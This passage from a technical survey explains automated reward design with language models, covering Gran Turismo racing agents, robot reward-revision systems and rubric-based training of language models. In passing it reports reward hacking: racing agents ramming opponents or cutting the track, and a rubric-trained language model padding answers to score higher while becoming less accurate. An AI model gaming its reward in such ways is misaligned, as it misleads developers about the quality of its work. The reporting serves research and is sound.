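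Tandon and colleagues tested Reward Copilot on the pole and on Redis, a database whose settings the policy adjusts to process requests faster. Its rewards did about as well as Eureka's on a common fitness function and met the specifications more often. The second result is expected, because Reward Copilot selects for meeting the specifications and Eureka does not. The Redis specification is also effectively a fitness function, because its only metric is the average number of requests per second, which must be at least 9,500 and should be maximised.

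## Gran Turismo: comparing trained racing agents in pairs

LEARN-Opt and Reward Copilot need a person or a model to turn the goal into a formula. Good sportsmanship in motor racing is hard to write as a formula because stewards watch replays and decide on penalties case by case. When Sony AI trained GT Sophy, a racing agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo, its researchers had neither precise rules nor a dataset of rulings to learn from, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). A week before its first public event in 2021, the agent crashed into opponents on purpose in internal tests, and the team had to change the reward and retrain it. GT Sophy lost that event to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70, then won the rematch by 104 to 52. Its reward function has eight components and took years of adjustment.

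In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Michel Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tried to produce a comparable reward from one sentence, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". (Eureka's lead author is a different Ma.) Their search uses no fitness function. A vision-language model compares the trained agents two at a time to choose a winner, and then a person or a model describes how the winner drives. The experiments vary these two steps separately, which gives some idea of how well a model does each.

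### One round of the search

Each round has six steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a commented list of the variables that describe the race, but no simulator code. It plans the reward components in plain English, then writes them in Python with a weight for each. The system collects ten rewards in this way.
2. A filter compares the ten rewards with the judge's past preferences and keeps five.
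3. The system trains one agent on each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of agents, which makes ten comparisons.
5. A statistical model turns the ten verdicts into a ranking, and the top agent wins the round.
6. A person watches the winner and writes comments. The next prompt contains these comments, the winner's code, the plans from earlier rounds, and the total for each reward component at intervals during training.

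A full training run of 1,500 epochs takes about ten days on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The search trains each candidate for only 300 epochs, or 1.8 million steps, and reuses driving experience from the previous winner to speed up learning. At the same rate per epoch, the 20 candidates in a four-round search would still take about 40 days of machine time. Only the final reward gets full training runs, which start from scratch.

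A race lasts 10 to 30 minutes, too long for GPT-4.1 to process at a useful frame rate. The system therefore takes the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, and cuts it into 15-second clips at ten frames per second. GPT-4.1 receives a clip from each agent, together with the game's data for every frame, and describes and compares the driving. It then reads the descriptions of all the clips and must name one agent as better. Michel Ma and colleagues found it important to show the clips in pairs, because a description can contain mistakes and still be right about which agent drove better.

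The judge therefore never sees the end of most races. The opening minutes are probably the most informative, though, because the agent starts last and has to pass many cars. An earlier Gran Turismo study, *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025), found that most collisions happened at the first corner.

### Ranking five agents from ten verdicts

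The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent i a positive strength πᵢ. The probability that agent i beats agent j is

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

An agent with twice the strength of another should win two out of three comparisons between them. RL-VLM-F applies the same formula to pairs of images, using exp r(s) as each image's strength. The Elo ratings in REvolve also have this form.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a simple way to fit the strengths. Start with every strength at 1, then repeatedly replace each one with

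πᵢ = (wins of i) / Σⱼ 1/(πᵢ + πⱼ),

where the sum covers the other agents and each pair meets once. The strengths settle at the values for which every agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

Here is an invented set of ten verdicts:

| Agent | Beats | Wins | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 2.49 |
| B | C, E | 2 | 1.00 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1.00 |
| D | B, E | 2 | 1.00 |
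| E | A | 1 | 0.40 |

On the first pass, A's strength becomes 3/(4 × ½) = 1.5 and E's becomes 1/(4 × ½) = 0.5. Further passes, followed by rescaling so that B has a strength of 1, produce the values in the table. The fitted chance that A beats B is 2.49/3.49, or 71%. A still comes first despite the verdict for E over A, which looks like an upset because its fitted chance is only 14%.

But counting wins would have given the same order. Butler and Whelan point out that this always happens when every pair is compared equally often, as it is here. If two agents share the lead with three wins each, their strengths are also equal, and the system needs another way to separate them. An agent that wins all four comparisons has no finite strength, because a higher value always fits the verdicts slightly better, but that agent is the obvious choice.

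The model would be more useful for comparisons between rounds. As in the Decision-Language Model, the judge compares only the current candidates, and the search returns the winner of the last round even if an earlier winner was better. Adding the previous winner to each round would require five more comparisons but no more training. The comparison would not be entirely fair, since newer agents learn partly from the old winner's experience, but it could reveal a serious decline.

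### Good sportsmanship, with and without a person's comments

The main experiment used one track and one car. Michel Ma and colleagues ran ten independent searches of four rounds under each of three conditions:

- **Five candidates, human comments.** This is the full system. One of the researchers wrote the comments.
- **One candidate, human comments.** GPT-4o writes a single reward per round, so there is nothing to filter or choose. This is essentially Text2Reward.
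- **Five candidates, model comments.** A language model summarises the winner's driving in place of the person.

To grade the final agents, the researchers ran each one in 100 four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, starting from last place, and kept the middle half of the results. They measured fair driving roughly, by time in contact with other cars and time off the track. They added the second measure because some agents took illegal shortcuts. To set a limit for each measure, they trained GT Sophy five times with its expert-written reward and took the worst figure. They disqualified any agent that exceeded either limit and counted it as finishing last. GT Sophy can't exceed limits set by its own worst results, which biases the comparison in its favour.

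| Condition | Agents within the limits | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five candidates, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One candidate, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five candidates, model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The best agent from the full system finished an average of 243 metres from the leading car, compared with 318 for GT Sophy and 549 for a human expert with over 25 years of experience in the series. This is an impressive result for a reward that began as one sentence. But the researchers used racing statistics to identify the three agents that beat GT Sophy, and a user without those statistics would not know which agents they were. The same judge could at least compare all ten finalists with each other, which would take 45 comparisons.

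The drop from ten valid agents to three is the clearest finding, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.003). GPT-4.1 chose the winners in both five-candidate conditions, so the drop came from replacing the person's diagnosis. That diagnosis took very little human effort. Only the comments on the first three winners can influence a later reward, so each search depended on three comments, far less feedback than REvolve requires from its evaluators.

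It is less clear how much the model's choice of winner helped. Michel Ma and colleagues note that picking winners at random would be roughly equivalent to training one candidate per round, so the one-candidate condition is a useful control. The full system did better on both counts (10 against 8 and 3 against 1), but with ten searches per condition, these differences could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.47 and 0.58). It is reasonable to think that selection helps, because the full system's final placings were also more consistent, but the experiment is too small to show by how much.

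Selection also cannot remove a fault that all the candidates share, even with more accurate verdicts. If all five bump other cars, the best of them does too, and the next set of rewards will probably have the same fault unless the prompt mentions it. Most of the disqualified agents in the model-comment condition probably failed this way, by exceeding the limits for contact or time off the track. The average performance of the candidates also diverged from round to round without the human comments.

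### What the model's comments lacked

The model's prompt asked for a detailed summary of the agent's behaviour in relation to the goal, but told the model to remain objective and not to judge any behaviour good or bad. It could report contact in a corner but was not supposed to call it a fault, whereas a person could write that the agent was too aggressive in corners. GPT-4o then had to work out what was wrong from a neutral description of the first three minutes. A model allowed to criticise might have done better, so the score of three out of ten applies to this prompt and does not show a general limit on how well models can diagnose problems.

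The person also had the advantage of being on the research team, so they knew the game and probably knew how the team would grade the agents. A comment about collisions would be a natural response to the video, but it would also direct the search towards one of the two measures that decided which agents were valid.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a study of language models revising text, separates three abilities: noticing an error, turning feedback into an effective change, and reliably finishing the revision. The racing experiment suggests that GPT-4o could turn feedback into effective changes reasonably well, since it wrote the revisions in every condition and all ten searches succeeded when a person described the fault. The failure was mainly in noticing the fault or identifying it as a fault.

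Another racing experiment, in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), supports the same conclusion. A language model and a human expert each adjusted reward weights using the same table of figures, such as success rate and average speed. The language model reduced off-road occurrences from 83.2% to 14.8% and raised average speed from 121 to 135 km/h. Its results were competitive with the expert's. But someone had already chosen the figures, so the model did not have to find the problem in a video.

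### How often the model and people agree

Michel Ma and colleagues also tested the choice of winners directly. They took ten random rounds from the full system, each with five agents and therefore ten pairs. Ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 of these pairs from video, without seeing the model's verdicts, and at least two people judged every pair. GPT-4.1 judged the pairs with three kinds of input:

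| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 78.54% |
| Model with people, video and game data | 74.14% |
| Model with people, game data only | 71.48% |
| Model with people, video only | 62.96% |

Random guessing would agree with people's choices 50% of the time. With both kinds of input, the model agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. In the full experiment, it also tended to choose the agents that people ranked highest within a round.

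The researchers treat the 78.54% as an upper bound for the model, but a very good judge could exceed it. Suppose that each pair has a correct answer, that every person finds it with probability q, and that their errors are independent. Two people then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

This equals 0.785 when q is about 0.88. A judge who was always right would therefore agree with each person 88% of the time. On the same assumptions, GPT-4.1 is right about 82% of the time with video and data, and about 67% with video alone. These figures are rough because real pairs differ in difficulty, but they show that the disagreement comes from the people as well as the model.

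Most of the model's agreement came from the game data. Adding video raised agreement by less than three percentage points, which could be chance with only 100 pairs. The people had only the video and did far better with it than the model did. This weakness matters for using such a judge outside a simulator, where exact positions and speeds may not be available. The result is for GPT-4.1, and newer models may interpret video better.

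An agreement rate also doesn't show which pairs the model gets wrong. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges whose errors fell on pairs of similar quality recovered the overall ranking much better than those whose errors fell on very unequal pairs. In tests of real models on school texts and student essays, the quality of a model's ranking correlated strongly (0.90) with how consistently it judged very unequal pairs when shown them in both orders. The correlation with its consistency over all pairs was weaker (0.56) and not statistically significant.

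The racing judge compares each pair once and cannot declare a tie. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that models forced to choose between two answers often picked unstable winners, even when their own scores for the two barely differed. This does little harm to the choice of racing agent, because either of two nearly equal agents will do. But the system also stores every verdict for the filter, which gives a nearly random verdict as much weight as a clear preference.

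### Screening rewards before training

The filter is meant to save training runs by rejecting unpromising rewards beforehand. CARD also tests new rewards on old trajectories, but it needs success labels from the environment. The racing system uses the judge's stored preferences. For each stored pair, it calculates the average reward per step that the new reward would have given each agent, and checks whether the agent that the judge preferred comes out ahead. If this happens in P of n pairs, the *trajectory alignment coefficient* is

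(2P − n) / n.

The score is 1 if the reward matches every preference, 0 if it matches half of them, and −1 if it matches none. A reward that matches 7 of 10 preferences scores (14 − 10)/10 = 0.4. The filter keeps the five rewards with the highest scores.

The coefficient comes from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), which uses a version that also handles ties. In its example, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the reward for staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and this gamble form six pairs. The reward ranks five of them as most people would, so the coefficient is (2 × 5 − 6)/6 = 0.67.

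To test whether the coefficient helps people, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry and thirsty creature that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced. Participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. Their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale when they had the coefficient. The preferences used to compute the coefficient came from the true performance measure, which served as an ideal judge.

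The racing filter had far fewer preferences to use. No preferences are available in the first round, so the filter cannot distinguish between the ten rewards. Each round adds ten preferences, for 40 per search, but the last ten arrive after the filter has made its final selection, so it never uses more than 30. When Michel Ma and colleagues pooled all 400 preferences from their ten searches and drew samples of different sizes, the coefficient needed about 100 preferences to predict the judge's later verdicts comfortably better than chance. They conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results.

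Simple statistics explain much of this. If a reward agrees at random with each of n independent preferences, the coefficient has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 preferences, 0.18 for 30 and 0.10 for 100. With 30 preferences, a score of 0.2 could easily be luck. The real noise is probably greater, because the 30 verdicts involve only 15 agents and some of the verdicts are wrong.

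Even the threshold of 100 may be optimistic. The test scored predictions on all 400 preferences, including the sample used to calculate the coefficient, so larger samples overlapped more with the preferences being predicted. A random sample from ten searches is also more varied than the same number of preferences from one search. Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated at 0.83 with those from 1,200, but 12 ranked trajectories produce up to 66 pairs, and the researchers had chosen them to include poor, average and good behaviour.

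### Similar components, different weights

The ten rewards in a round tend to have similar components. Michel Ma and colleagues examined 200 rewards from the full system. All 200 rewarded progress and included components for collisions and for staying on the track, and 91% penalised jerky driving. GT Sophy's reward covers the same main categories. When the researchers adjusted only the weights in the generated rewards, almost all of them could reach a correlation of nearly 1 with the best reward the system had found. The search was therefore mostly a matter of choosing weights, such as how much contact to accept in return for a better position.

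Yang and colleagues found that language models are better at choosing reward components than at setting their weights, and the racing results fit this. The researchers took two rewards that had produced poor agents and tuned their weights to match the best reward. The first agent improved. The second finished in better positions but collided more, even though its new reward correlated almost perfectly with the best one on recorded driving. Such a correlation evidently does not guarantee the same behaviour after training.

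Pairwise preferences offer a way to set the weights without a numerical score. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, replace the count of agreements with a smooth formula that a learning algorithm can maximise, the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

Here G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the judge prefers the first and −1 if it prefers the second, and α controls how sharply the formula responds to small differences between the totals. The formula's value is higher when the preferred trajectory has the higher total, and tanh limits the influence of any one badly misranked pair.

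In Gran Turismo, Muslimani and colleagues used 118 preferences to learn weights for aggressive and for timid driving. For the timid style, the collision penalty rose from its default of 0.5 to 2.4 and the reward for overtaking fell to zero. The resulting agents had fewer collisions and went off the track less often, but finished in worse positions. The researchers based these preferences on measures such as collisions and overtaking attempts, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a language model's less reliable verdicts. The method would also need more preferences than one racing search collects.

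### Driving backwards and drifting

Michel Ma and colleagues also used the system for two behaviours that nobody had tried to train in Gran Turismo 7. One instruction was to "race as fast as possible in reverse at all times", and the other was to race normally but drift as much as possible. Both agents also had to obey the rules of motorsport. Human evaluators judged that a single search was enough to produce each behaviour.

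These agents are a useful demonstration because no expert-written reward existed for either task, but they also have the least evidence behind them. The researchers ran one search for each and say they cannot comment on how close the driving is to optimal. A short formula could measure speed in reverse or how far a car slides sideways, so these goals are less vague than good sportsmanship. The searches also kept the human comments. Sony AI describes the work as a system that produces reward code from a text description and doesn't mention the person giving feedback, but the researchers say they still need one for consistent results.

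## Reward Design Agent: diagnosing failures from video

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ask a vision-language model to look for faults, whereas the prompt in the Gran Turismo experiments told the model to describe the winner's driving without calling anything a fault. Their system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), has the model watch each trained robot, score it on every stage of the task, describe what went wrong and revise the reward code. A person writes the instruction but gives no feedback during the search.

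### Marks for each stage of a task

In one RDA task, a simulated humanoid must push a large box to a target. GPT-5 receives the instruction, a picture of the scene and the simulator's code, and splits the task into subtasks. For this task it wrote seven: stand upright, walk behind the box, place both hands on its rear face, line up with the destination, push while keeping balance, keep the push smooth, and stop within 0.1 metres of the target.

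GPT-5 then writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of components that follow the subtasks. RDA trains a policy on each candidate and records three runs of that policy. For each run, GPT-5 sees 20 video frames and a log of the reward components, then scores every subtask and explains each score in writing. Lee and colleagues define the score as any number from 0 to 1, but their prompt allows only 0 (failure), 0.5 (partial success) and 1 (success).

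A candidate's score is the mean over its K runs and J subtasks:

s̄ = (1/KJ) Σₖ Σⱼ sₖⱼ

RDA picks the candidate with the highest s̄, so selection still depends on a single number. A model produces this number by judging behaviour, whereas Eureka computes its score with a function that a person wrote.

Before a winning candidate is chosen, GPT-5 also summarises the reasons across each candidate's runs. It then uses the winner's summary to decide whether to reword one subtask. Next, it writes new candidates, each of which should make one main change to the winning reward. The search lasts five rounds, and new policies can start from the previous winner's network.

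Subtask marks are especially useful when every candidate fails. In another task, a robot arm has to plug a charger into a socket to within 5 millimetres. In one recorded run, the arm picked up the charger, carried it to the socket and hovered there. The benchmark's success test gives this run 0, the same as a run in which the arm never touched the charger. GPT-5 gave the five subtasks 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, a mean of 0.70. It also suggested, plausibly, that the arm stopped at the socket because the reward for being near it had levelled off, so pushing further added almost no reward until the charger was fully in.

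### The robot that pushed with its torso

In the box example, the humanoid crouched, leaned its upper body against the box and slid it towards the target. GPT-5 scored the hand subtask 0.5 and described the hands' contact with the box as weak, citing logged contact values of 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40. It then reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms flat on the rear face, and changed the reward to match.

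The new code gives each hand a contact score, c_L and c_R, between 0 and 1. It multiplies the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two:

r_forward = (1 − exp(−v)) × min(c_L, c_R)

Here v is the box's speed towards the target. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the code multiplies the forward reward by the minimum, 0.1, rather than the average, 0.5. It multiplies the reward for getting the box closer to the target by the same factor. The robot therefore earns little by leaning on the box with its torso, however far the box moves.

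The success rate could not have led to this revision. The benchmark's test only checks whether the box is within 0.1 metres of the target along the floor. A robot that uses its hands, leans with its torso or throws the box scores 1 if the box ends up there. In the recorded run the box stopped just short, so the robot scores 0, which does not reflect what the hands did either. Over the whole search, RDA reached full success on this task within two rounds, when its alignment score, a separate rating of how well the behaviour matches the instruction, was only 0.30. Alignment rose to 0.68 in later rounds.

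Whether the torso push is a fault depends on the instruction, and Lee and colleagues give three versions of it. In the version beside their worked example, the robot must stand behind the package, maintain contact and push it, which a robot leaning with its torso arguably does. A shorter version elsewhere in the main text and a longer one in the appendix both specify two hands. HumanoidBench, the benchmark that contains this task, has no written instructions, so the researchers had to decide how strict to make theirs.

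### Faults that the diagnosis can miss

The contact score in the revised code measures how close the hand is to the centre of the box's rear face, rather than whether it touches the box. The score falls as exp(−5d), where d is that distance in metres. If the robot presses both palms flat on the box, each 0.2 metres from the centre, each hand scores about 0.37. GPT-5 uses these values as evidence in the next round, so it could easily report weak contact again when the robot is doing what the subtask asks. The video might prevent this mistake, but Lee and colleagues list imperfect fine-grained visual reasoning among the system's limitations.

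GPT-5 may also have missed the reason why the box stopped short. It suggested that the final placement was not precise enough. But in the first draft of the reward that Lee and colleagues print, success pays a bonus of 8 and ends the episode, while the other components can pay up to 1.1 at every step. The discount factor is 0.98, so a robot that earns 0.5 a step by waiting beside the target can expect a discounted total of about

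0.5 / (1 − 0.98) = 25.

Waiting therefore earns more reward than finishing. This may explain why the box sat almost still for nearly 200 steps until time ran out, but the log lists components that are not in the printed draft, so the policy may have trained on different code. Still, a video cannot show that a reward favors waiting, and the prompt for judging runs leaves out the simulator code that ends the episode.

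Rewording subtasks also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. The box run's seven subtask scores were 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, a mean of 0.64. Under the stricter wording, the same run might get 0 for the hands, which would lower its mean to 0.57. A later policy could therefore behave better than an earlier one and still score lower. This matters because RDA returns the best reward from all five rounds. Lee and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for the changed wording, but scoring the previous best policy's videos again with the new list would fix the problem without extra training.

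### The success test is still in the prompts

RDA picks a winner without using the benchmark's success test, but the test still influences the search. The simulator code given to GPT-5 for writing subtasks and rewards includes the test. The prompts also call for a large success bonus in the reward, so the policy trains partly on the test. The log then records whether the robot earned the bonus, and in both printed examples GPT-5 cites the missing bonus as evidence of failure.

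RDA therefore shows that a model can supplement an existing test of whether a robot completed a task by judging how the robot did it. This is useful because many tasks have a crude test of this kind. But the experiments don't show how well RDA would work for a goal such as good sportsmanship, where nobody has written a test for the model to use.

### Results on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, from the ManiSkill benchmark, and four whole-body tasks for a humanoid. They also ran their own version of Eureka with GPT-5 and the same training budget. For alignment, GPT-4.1 watched videos of the final policies and rated how well they followed the instruction. The success rate comes from each benchmark's own test. All figures are averages over three random seeds:

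| Source of the reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success test used as the reward | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(For the handwritten humanoid rewards, the paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08, but its results for individual tasks average to the figures above.)

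RDA's lead on the tabletop tasks comes from two of them. On the charger task, RDA succeeded 67% of the time and Eureka never did. On the task of lifting a peg upright, both always succeeded, but GPT-4.1 scored the alignment of Eureka's policies at 0.46 and RDA's at 1.00. Over the other ten tasks, Eureka's average alignment was slightly higher than RDA's (0.96 against 0.94). Eureka also had a higher success rate when the charger task is excluded (0.95 against 0.92). So the video added no measurable benefit for most short tasks, and Lee and colleagues also think reward statistics are probably enough for simpler manipulation.

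The humanoid results vary much more:

| Humanoid task | RDA: alignment | Eureka: alignment | RDA: success | Eureka: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver the package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and leave | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The package task is the best evidence for RDA. RDA and Eureka both nearly always got the package to the target, but Eureka's policy threw it there, while RDA's pushed it. The project page, *RDA*, describes RDA as the only method to solve package delivery, which is true only if solving the task requires moving the package in the intended way.

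The basketball result is hard to believe. RDA's policies never passed the success test, yet they got a perfect alignment score. GPT-4.1's instructions reserve the top rating for videos with "all actions and goals performed as intended". Lee and colleagues write that the rewards for catching the ball consistently discouraged the robot from learning to throw it. It looks as if GPT-4.1 gave the top rating to a robot that caught the ball but didn't make a basket. Without this task, RDA's average humanoid alignment falls to 0.60 and Eureka's to 0.46, so RDA's lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

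### What the video contributes

Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, the charger and the package:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| + starting from the previous winner's network | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| + analysis of the videos | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| + subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came with the video analysis. Splitting the task into subtasks barely changed alignment, although it may have helped with success. The gain was large, but it was measured on two of the tasks where RDA beat Eureka by the most, so the average benefit is probably much smaller.

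The comparison also can't separate the effect of selecting a candidate from the effect of diagnosing failures, because RDA uses the same analysis to pick the winning candidate and to guide GPT-5's changes. The racing experiments varied these steps separately, and the quality of the diagnosis made the clearer difference there.

Another test on the same two tasks varied the number of candidates per round:

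| Candidates per round | Policies trained in five rounds | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

With only one candidate per round, there is no selection, so any improvement has to come from GPT-5's diagnosis. The single-candidate version scored higher than Eureka on alignment (0.46 against 0.31) but much lower on success (0.20 against 0.50). More candidates helped a great deal, which suggests that selection matters too. But the eight-candidate version also trained eight times as many policies. A fairer test would match that number by giving the single-candidate version 40 rounds.

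The full system's scores in the first of these tests match those for eight candidates. The main tabletop experiment used only four, which may be why RDA's success rate on the charger was only 67% in that experiment. Extra candidates add a lot of computing time for the humanoid, where a full search with eight per round takes 240 to 360 hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 20 to 40 hours for a tabletop search.

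*Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Narin, 2024) tested more directly whether video improves the revisions. Its system extends Eureka by giving GPT-4V an image of the robot before it writes the first rewards, and 200 frames of the best policy's training before each revision. The system still selects the best rewards with a handwritten fitness function, the distance gained per step. In one experiment, GPT-4V revised the same reward with and without the video, writing 32 new versions each time. On the Ant task, the best version scored 6.13 with video and 3.38 without it. On the humanoid task, the scores were 5.42 and 4.81.

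Each figure averages five training runs of one final reward, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if GPT-4V wrote another 32 versions. That variation could be large. In a separate test of the still image alone, adding it raised the Ant's score from 1.76 to 6.38 but lowered the humanoid's from 5.33 to 3.17. A picture of an idle humanoid is unlikely to do that much harm, so part of the drop may come from variation between rewards. Narin calls the findings tentative, and they concern only how fast the robots run. RDA's more interesting claim is that video reveals faults that a speed score doesn't measure.

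### Who checks the alignment score

The evidence for that claim is mostly GPT-4.1's ratings. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for grading because GPT-5 had run the search and might favour its own choices. This is sensible, but both models come from OpenAI and may misread a video in the same way. If both count a catch as a completed basketball task, the search will favour robots that only catch, and the final grade won't reveal the mistake. Lee and colleagues report no human ratings of any policy, even in the appendix, so nobody has measured how often GPT-4.1 is right about these videos.

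The published scores also don't quite match how the researchers say they computed them. They describe 60 ratings per task (three seeds, five videos and four ratings of each video) on a scale from 1 to 5, divided by 5. The lowest possible score would then be 0.20, but some scores are 0.00. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 would explain the zeros. But all 64 scores for individual tasks are multiples of 1/24, to two decimal places, whereas an average of 60 ratings rescaled this way could be any multiple of 1/240. Six ratings per task would produce this pattern, so the scores may rest on far fewer ratings than the paper describes.

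ROOT, the later system by Sadikoglu and colleagues, has stronger checks. It also revises rewards after a model watches the trained robot, but it keeps every attempt in a tree and can return to an earlier one. A language model then compares written descriptions of all the policies and picks the best match, so the final choice needs no numerical score, even from a model. People preferred ROOT's policies to those of other systems in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons, a modest advantage.

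Sadikoglu and colleagues also measured the robots' gaits from simulator data, and these measurements sometimes contradict the video ratings. For a four-legged robot that should trot, the policy from an older system, Language to Rewards, was rated 4.61 out of 5 for alignment, close to the best rating of 4.67. But its accuracy on the simulator's measure was only 9.8%, against 86.8% for ROOT. The measure multiplies scores for staying upright, keeping to the right speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so one low score could give a decent trot a low result. Still, the two policies' video ratings are so close that they are a poor guide to which policy does the task.

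Other systems revise rewards from video. *CRAFT* (2025) does so for teams of robots and, like RDA, splits the task into subtasks. *VIRAL* (2025) can take feedback from a person or from a video model's description of the policy.

Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy* (2026) uses both video and code to evaluate policies. A user types a request such as "do a backflip". One language model agent writes the reward and another writes code to evaluate the result, much as LEARN-Opt writes its own metrics. The system trains policies with several seeds and settings. The code and a vision-language model then evaluate them separately, and a further step combines the two evaluations. If the combined result falls below a threshold (0.7 in one of the examples), an agent diagnoses the failure, rewrites the reward and may adjust the training settings. Otherwise the search stops, whereas RDA always runs for five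 rounds.

A code-based judge and a video model could each catch failures that the other misses. Code can check whether a charger is within 5 millimetres of its final position, which is hard to see in 20 frames, and a video model can detect a robot leaning on a box even if nobody thought to measure its hands. The combined verdict would still be wrong if both judges worked from the same misreading of the request. Krafton AI's guide to the software gives no results, so it is unclear how much the second judge helps in practice.

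## Revising grading rubrics while a language model is trained

The policy can also be a language model that writes answers. For an open-ended request, such as a literature survey or a film script, no simulator or answer key can show whether the result is good. Developers therefore often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for that request. Another language model, the grader, checks the answer against each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Since late 2025, several systems have had a language model revise the rubric during training, based on the policy's current answers.

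### A weighted checklist as the reward

If criterion k has weight wₖ and the grader gives the answer a mark gₖ between 0 and 1, the reward is

S = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights).

Faults have negative weights, so an answer scores 1 if it meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric has one criterion, with weight 9, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention it, but one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both score 9/9 = 1. If the rubric gains a second criterion, with weight 3, for leaving out irrelevant detail, the answer without the remark scores 12/12 = 1 and the other scores 9/12 = 0.75.

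New criteria can also introduce mistakes. Rezaei and colleagues suggest a criterion that rewards the first answer for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky too, so this criterion would reward a false statement.

These systems mostly train with GRPO, an algorithm that has the policy write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

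Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A criterion that every answer meets raises all the rewards equally, so it cancels out and teaches the policy nothing. This can happen to a whole rubric. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers eventually got full marks on 41.2% of the prompts.

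### What a fixed rubric misses

A policy can also score well on a rubric while its answers get worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case where a grader with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for mentioning something. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims. These answers met more of the criteria but were less accurate and less concise.

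A better grader cannot fully solve this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a grader can apply every criterion correctly and still favour the worse answer if the rubric omits that answer's faults. Someone has to add the missing criteria, and it is hard to predict which faults a policy will develop.

### DR Tulu: new criteria at every step

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, train a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and write long answers with citations. They first fine-tune the model on example answers and then train it with a changing rubric:

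1. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and a language model turns the results into an initial rubric, unless the question came with one. These criteria stay for the whole run.
2. At each training step, the policy searches for information and writes several answers to the question.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the answers and writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria cover strengths or facts that the rubric lacks. Negative criteria cover bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to get a better citation score.
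4. GPT-4.1-mini marks every answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. The system drops any added criterion on which all the answers got the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps only the top few.

The policy also earns smaller rewards for correct formatting, searching and good citations.

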